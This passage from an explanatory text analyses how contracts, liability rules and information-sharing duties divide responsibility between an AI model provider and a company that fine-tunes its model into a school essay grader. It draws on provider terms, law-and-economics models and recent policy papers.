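The two companies behind the essay grader have a contract with each other and may also have duties to the pupil. The contract helps determine which company ultimately pays for a wrong score, and therefore which has a financial reason to prevent similar errors.

### The terms that providers offer

A firm that builds a product on OpenAI's models accepts a standard agreement, which includes OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and *Service terms* (2026), both updated in November. The table compares these terms with Apache 2.0, the open-source licence OpenAI chose for its downloadable model gpt-oss-120b. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's damages and legal costs if that party is sued.

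| Subject | OpenAI's API | gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Grading and other high-stakes uses | Allowed if a human reviews actions that materially affect people, including in education | No restriction in the licence |
| Accuracy | The customer alone must check that the output suits its purpose | The user takes on the risks of using the model |
| Warranty | The service will match its documentation, but is otherwise "as is" | None |
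| Liability to the other party | Normally no more than the customer's fees for the past 12 months | None, unless the law or a written agreement requires it |
| Fine-tuned models | No separate promise about how they behave | Anyone may modify the model and sell the result |
| Indemnities | OpenAI covers claims over intellectual property; the customer covers claims over its own product | A seller that offers its customers a warranty must protect the original developers from resulting claims |

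The clauses on warranties, liability and indemnities come from the May 2025 version of the agreement. OpenAI has since replaced that version, but ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, found in August that the agreement still excluded liability for indirect damages.

The rule on human review doesn't specify how careful the review must be, so a teacher with 48 seconds per essay might satisfy it. OpenAI could suspend a grading company that skipped the review. The agreement gives no rights to outsiders, however, so a pupil could not sue to enforce the rule.

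The liability cap can be far smaller than the harm. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) lists OpenAI's prices for an older model as $6 per million tokens for fine-tuning and $12 per million for use. At those prices, fine-tuning on the 50 million tokens of scored essays would cost $300, and scoring 10,000 exam essays would cost $120 if each took 1,000 tokens including the rubric. A company with no other customers could therefore normally claim at most $420 from the provider. The 150 pupils who wrongly failed in the earlier example would lose $150,000 in total if each paid for a $1,000 private course.

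These figures also help explain why providers want a cap. To insure against the whole loss, the provider would have to charge this customer more than 350 times as much. If it spread the cost over all its customers, firms with harmless products would pay for the risky ones.

But the cap protects OpenAI more than the grading company. If a pupil sued OpenAI over the grader, the grading company would have to cover OpenAI's damages and legal costs, and the cap does not apply to indemnities. The indemnity makes no exception for faults in the base model.

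The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, complains that developers use such contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. This is partly true of the grader, because the company can test it for a dialect gap but can't correct the provider's original training. The institute's proposal would not help the pupil, because it would make developers strictly liable only for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

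OpenAI does accept one large risk by covering API customers, with no cap, against claims that the model's output infringes someone's copyright. Exceptions include cases where the customer modified the output or had no right to use its fine-tuning files. It makes sense for the provider to carry this risk because it chose the original training text, which customers can't inspect. The same reasoning would support an indemnity for a dialect gap in the base model, but the agreement doesn't include one.

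Some terms may discourage the tests that a careful customer would run. The business terms of xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, forbid customers from using tools to "benchmark" its services. Read literally, this would rule out tests comparing the original model with the grader. OpenAI allows evaluation and benchmarking but prohibits "unsolicited safety testing". A test for a dialect gap probably counts as evaluation, though a cautious lawyer might want OpenAI to confirm this.

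The customer also bears the burden when a provider withdraws a model. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, including customers' fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A company with a grader built on either model has three months, in the middle of the school year, to build and test a replacement.

Teachers who make their own tools are in a similar position to the company. Under OpenAI's service terms, someone who builds a custom GPT is solely responsible, as far as OpenAI is concerned, for output based on their instructions. A teacher who sets up a marking tool for one year group might not realise this.

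### Why the pupil still has a claim

A contract binds only the parties that agreed to it. The pupil never accepted the cap, the disclaimer or the clause that sends disputes to private arbitration, so these terms can't take away any legal claim the pupil has.

An indemnity can change who ultimately pays. In the earlier European example, a defective grader caused a pupil's depression, and the treatment cost €6,000. Suppose the base model was defective and the pupil successfully sues its provider. The provider pays the €6,000, then recovers it from the grading company under the indemnity. The pupil is no worse off, but the company has paid for the provider's mistake. If the company is bankrupt, the provider cannot collect and bears the loss itself.

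The pupil might instead sue the grading company, which could then seek recourse from the provider. It is less certain whether the contract's cap would limit that claim, because the right to recourse comes from legislation and its details depend on national law.

Liability is supposed to compensate people who are harmed and give companies a reason to be careful. An indemnity can defeat the second purpose. A legislature may make the provider liable so that it will test its model, but the provider has less reason to test if it expects a customer to pay.

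### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should aim to minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party will then take a precaution whenever it costs less than the harm it prevents.

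Suppose the grader is expected to cause $100,000 of harm. The fine-tuning company can halve this by spending $10,000 on testing. The provider can halve whatever harm remains by spending $8,000 on better documentation of its model's weaknesses.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Testing only | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Documentation only | 8 | 50 | 58 |
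| Both | 18 | 25 | 43 |

The provider is the cheapest cost avoider by a small margin, but if it acted alone, the total would be 58, 15 more than if both parties acted. Looking for a single best party is therefore a mistake when each can do something useful that the other can't.

If the company bears the whole loss, it will test, because spending 10 saves it 50. The provider bears none of the loss, so it will write the documentation only if someone pays it. Once the company has tested, documentation would reduce its loss from 50 to 25. The company should be willing to pay up to 25 for it, and the provider should accept anything above 8, so both gain from any price in between. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties who can bargain freely and at no cost will make such deals no matter which of them is liable. If the provider bore the loss instead, it could pay the company between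 10 and 25 to test.

The law can also get both parties to act without a deal by dividing the loss between them. If the other party has already acted, each precaution saves 25. The company will test if it bears at least 10/25 of the loss, or 40%. The provider will document its model if it bears at least 8/25, or 32%. Both will act if the company's share is between 40% and 68%. No court could know these costs exactly, but the range is wide enough for a rough division to work. An indemnity that moved the whole loss back to the company would remove the provider's financial reason to document its model.

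This assumes that the companies pay for the harm. But many pupils won't know they have lost anything, and purely financial losses are hard to recover in both Europe and the United States. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, testing costs it 10 and saves it 5, so it has no financial reason to test. That changes only if it expects to pay for at least a fifth. Otherwise the loss stays with the pupils, who can do the least to prevent it.

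### Why the companies may not reach a deal

One obstacle is that the provider knows more about its model's weaknesses than the company does, and the company can't judge the documentation before seeing it. Suppose the company thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the documentation will halve its loss, saving it 25. It will then value the documentation at 6.25, which is less than the 8 it costs to write, so there is no deal, even if the provider knows that its model has a serious dialect gap. The provider could reveal the gap to prove that the documentation was valuable, but then the company would already have the information it was supposed to buy.

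Unequal bargaining power has a less direct effect. A powerful provider could charge 24 for documentation worth 25 and keep nearly all the gain, but the pupils would still be better protected. The greater problem is that the provider offers thousands of small customers the same terms and won't negotiate with each of them. The two parties together gain 17 from the deal (25 − 8), so it isn't worth making if legal fees are 20.

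Having many customers creates another difficulty. The provider can write the documentation once and give it to everyone, so each customer would prefer that the others pay for it. If the documentation costs 8 and would save each of ten grading companies 2, it is worth 20 in total, but no single company would pay 8 to save 2. This is a good argument for making documentation a legal duty instead of leaving it to individual deals.

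A fine-tuning company with little money may not pay for precautions. Suppose the harm is spread over many pupils and the company has assets of 20. It will lose everything whether the pupils' claims come to 100, 50 or 25, so testing and documentation save it nothing. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Lawmakers could require grading companies to carry insurance, and an insurer might insist on tests before selling a policy. Alternatively, lawmakers could let the injured person claim from the provider as well, which would give the provider a reason to check which customers it supplies.

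The possibility that nobody will pay is also a reason to regulate before harm occurs. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that liability after the event is inadequate by itself, and in some respects perverse, for governing the most advanced AI. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to ensure that developers investigate and reduce risks beforehand. There is a case for testing graders in advance too, because although a company could easily afford to compensate one pupil for a wrong grade, the harm is so small and hard to notice that few people will sue.

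### What formal models of the chain show

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) uses game theory to study the relationship between a model provider, the "generalist", and a firm that adapts its model, the "specialist". The two first agree on how to share revenue. The generalist then pays to improve the technology's performance, and the specialist can pay to improve it further. In one example, the generalist brings performance to 21 and the specialist raises it to 25. This earns revenue of 25, of which the generalist takes 80%.

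Laufer and colleagues find that, for a broad class of costs and revenues, both firms contribute under some agreements, even if one has much higher costs than the other. Some specialists instead free-ride by selling the technology without improving it, and others abstain. For example, a firm would be free-riding if it added only a logo and a login page to someone else's model and sold it as an essay grader.

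The model assumes that everyone knows each firm's costs, which removes much of the hidden information that can prevent a deal. It also concerns performance that brings in revenue, but a grader can earn plenty despite a dialect gap.

### When a weak safety rule backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, added safety and a regulator to the model. In the simplest version, the firms' profits are

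provider: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

company: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where β₀ is the level of safety that the provider reaches, β₁ is the final level after the company's work, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and δ is the provider's share of it. The constants c₀ and c₁ set the costs, which rise with the square of each firm's contribution, so every further improvement is more expensive than the last.

We can see the main result by choosing r = 8, an equal split of revenue, and c₀ = c₁ = 1.

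| Minimum safety required | Provider's level | Final level | Provider's profit | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 3.5 from the company only | 0 | 3.5 | 14 | 1.75 |
| 3 from the provider, 6 from the company | 3 | 6 | 15 | 15 |

With no rule, the provider and the company each add 2 units of safety, for a total of 4, because adding more would cost each firm more than the extra revenue it would receive. If a rule holds the company to a minimum of 3.5, the provider can stop investing, and the company must reach 3.5 by itself or leave the market. The company stays because it still makes a small profit, so the rule lowers the final product's safety from 4 to 3.5.

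Setting minimum safety levels for both firms makes the product safer and raises both firms' profits. Without a rule, each firm does too little safety work because it ignores the revenue that work brings to the other, and the rule commits both to doing more. Laufer and colleagues also simulated a provider with three specialists. A minimum for the specialists alone reduced safety in two of the three fields, but adding a minimum for the provider prevented the reduction.

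The EU AI Act somewhat resembles the second row, because nearly all of its duties for exam graders fall on the fine-tuning company. But a rule can backfire in this way only if the provider would otherwise have invested in safety. In the economic model, the provider does so because safer products earn more. A school district can't easily see a dialect gap and won't pay more for a grader without one, so the provider may have no safety investment to cut. The warning applies better to faults that customers notice, such as insulting comments on essays.

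### Competition between grading companies

Qian and colleagues examine a provider whose customers are two competing firms that fine-tune its model. They assume that a product's quality is the quality of the base model plus an amount that grows with the volume of fine-tuning data. The provider pays for the computing, and the firms pay to prepare their data. Buyers prefer cheaper and better products.

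When price competition intensifies, the firms use less data because lower prices leave them less to gain from higher quality. As a result, policies that encourage price competition help buyers only if computing or data preparation is expensive, and subsidies for computing help only if these costs are low. Policies that encourage quality competition always help buyers. They also raise the provider's profits and lower those of the firms that fine-tune, so grading companies might oppose them.

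An independent body could encourage competition on quality among essay graders by publishing test results for every product. But the buyers in the model correspond to school districts, and the model does not include pupils. Overall agreement with examiners can hide a gap between dialect groups, so competition would reduce that gap only if the published results included it.

### Fine-tuning as "capability reconfiguration"

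Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that liability rules fail to match responsibility with control because they mostly treat fine-tuning as an ordinary way of using a model. In Zhang's view, fine-tuning should instead count as "capability reconfiguration", since it changes how a model behaves, which risks it poses and which uses it suits.

Zhang builds a liability framework from five elements. The table applies them to the grader.

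| Element | What it could mean for the grader | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility based on the capability to control | The company answers for the essays and examiners it chose | Most of the dialect gap in the earlier experiment came from combining the model with the data |
| A duty of care throughout the fine-tuning lifecycle | The company tests before sale and after every retraining | The provider can force a change by retiring the base model |
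| Separate liability for data | The company pays if examiners' prejudiced scores cause harm | The same scores may do little harm with another model |
| An objective test of foreseeability for expanded capabilities | A court asks what a reasonable company would have foreseen, not what this one did | Some effects of fine-tuning have nothing to do with the task |
| Compulsory risk disclosure and record-keeping | The company tells districts about known gaps and keeps its data, versions and test results | It can't disclose a weakness that the provider has kept secret |

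Zhang also identifies four kinds of risk that fine-tuning creates, and the grader illustrates three of them. "Bias compounding" describes the dialect gap that the model and the data produced together. "Deployment mismatch" occurs when a district uses a grader made for practice essays in admissions. "Liability fragmentation" is the problem the pupil faces when each company blames the other. The fourth, "capability spillover", matters more for models that gain dangerous abilities than for one that produces scores.

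The record-keeping element seems the most valuable because it would preserve what investigators need for comparative tests. The objective test of foreseeability would also help, because a company could not use its failure to think about dialect as an excuse.

The proposal depends too heavily on whether a model was fine-tuned. A grader built with only a long prompt could have the same dialect gap. If only the firm that fine-tuned faced the stricter rules, companies would have a reason to use prompts even where fine-tuning would produce more accurate scores. The EU's Product Liability Directive avoids this problem because it applies regardless of the method the grader's maker used. Classifying fine-tuning differently would not by itself entitle a pupil to compensation for a lost school place.

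### What the parties need to tell each other

Every rule discussed so far requires the companies to share information with each other. The grading company can't test for a weakness it doesn't know about, and a court can't decide whether the provider was careless without knowing what the provider knew. Wu (2026) argues in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* that transparency duties, combined with rules on disclosing evidence, can help victims prove their case.

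The AI Act requires a written agreement between suppliers and makers of high-risk systems but gives few details about it. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, tries to supply them. He distinguishes "push", in which the party with the information offers it, from "pull", in which the other party asks for it. Push is better when the recipient doesn't know there is anything to ask about. The table applies this distinction to the grader and adds what the district should share.

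| Information | From | To | Push or pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weaknesses and the scope of past tests, including tests on dialect | Provider | Company | Push |
| Planned changes to the model | Provider | Company, then district | Push |
| Serious faults found in other products that use the model | Provider | Company | Push |
| Records of how the model handled a disputed essay | Provider, if it runs the model | Company | Pull |
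| The pass mark and what the scores decide | District | Company | Push |
| Corrected scores from appeals | District | Company, then provider | Push |

The third row may be the most useful to pupils, because a provider that learns of a dialect problem through a recruitment tool could warn the grading company before any pupil complains.

Providers have legitimate reasons not to publish everything, since test results may help competitors and details of security weaknesses may help attackers. Schnurr therefore suggests that they publish general information, share sensitive information with individual customers under confidentiality agreements, and give the most sensitive material to a regulator or trusted third party. The Act does not currently provide a separate legal basis for this last kind of disclosure. For the dialect gap, a confidential report to the company would usually be enough, because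 the company needs to know the size of the gap, not the model's weights.

Schnurr also wants to limit what customers can demand, so that suppliers are not overwhelmed by vague requests. A request should relate to a specific legal duty, and the more a component influences the system's risks, the more its supplier should have to explain. Under these limits, the grading company could ask a lot about the base model but very little about the service that stores its invoices.

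It is harder to decide how information should travel when several firms stand between the model provider and the grading company. If the company rents the model through a cloud service, it may have no contract with the provider. Schnurr would have each firm collect information from its own suppliers and pass it on. This is more practical than asking the grading company to find and contract with everyone in the chain, but a warning about dialect will reach the company only if every firm recognises that the warning matters. Schnurr acknowledges that the Act largely does not cover these earlier links and asks for guidance. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) also recommends voluntary model contract terms, which could save small companies from negotiating each clause.

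Schnurr would limit the duty to share to suppliers that have a direct contract with the company concerning its high-risk system. He would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses, as the Act's statutory opt-out already does in some cases, unless their conduct showed that they had accepted such a use. This would protect a firm that does not know its software is inside an exam grader. But it could also exempt a provider that knew its model had a serious dialect gap, if the company had downloaded the model without a contract. Publishing the known weaknesses alongside the model would solve much of this problem without requiring the provider to identify its users.

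Providers also need information from their customers. The AI Act doesn't require customers to share it, so the law firm Orrick advises providers to write this requirement into their contracts. Its suggested clauses include prompt reports of any fine-tuning, a right to audit the customer, limits on modifications, and an indemnity if the customer's breach leads to a fine for the provider.

But a company that might have to pay the provider's fine has a reason to report as little as possible. It would be more willing to report a dialect gap if the contract promised that an honest report would not be used against it.

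Such clauses are harder to combine with an open licence. To qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions, a provider must let people use, modify and redistribute its model freely, although the European Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions. A duty to report every modification might not count as proportionate, and the provider of a model with millions of downloads could hardly enforce it. The provider could still publish an address for reporting faults and send warnings to anyone who signed up.
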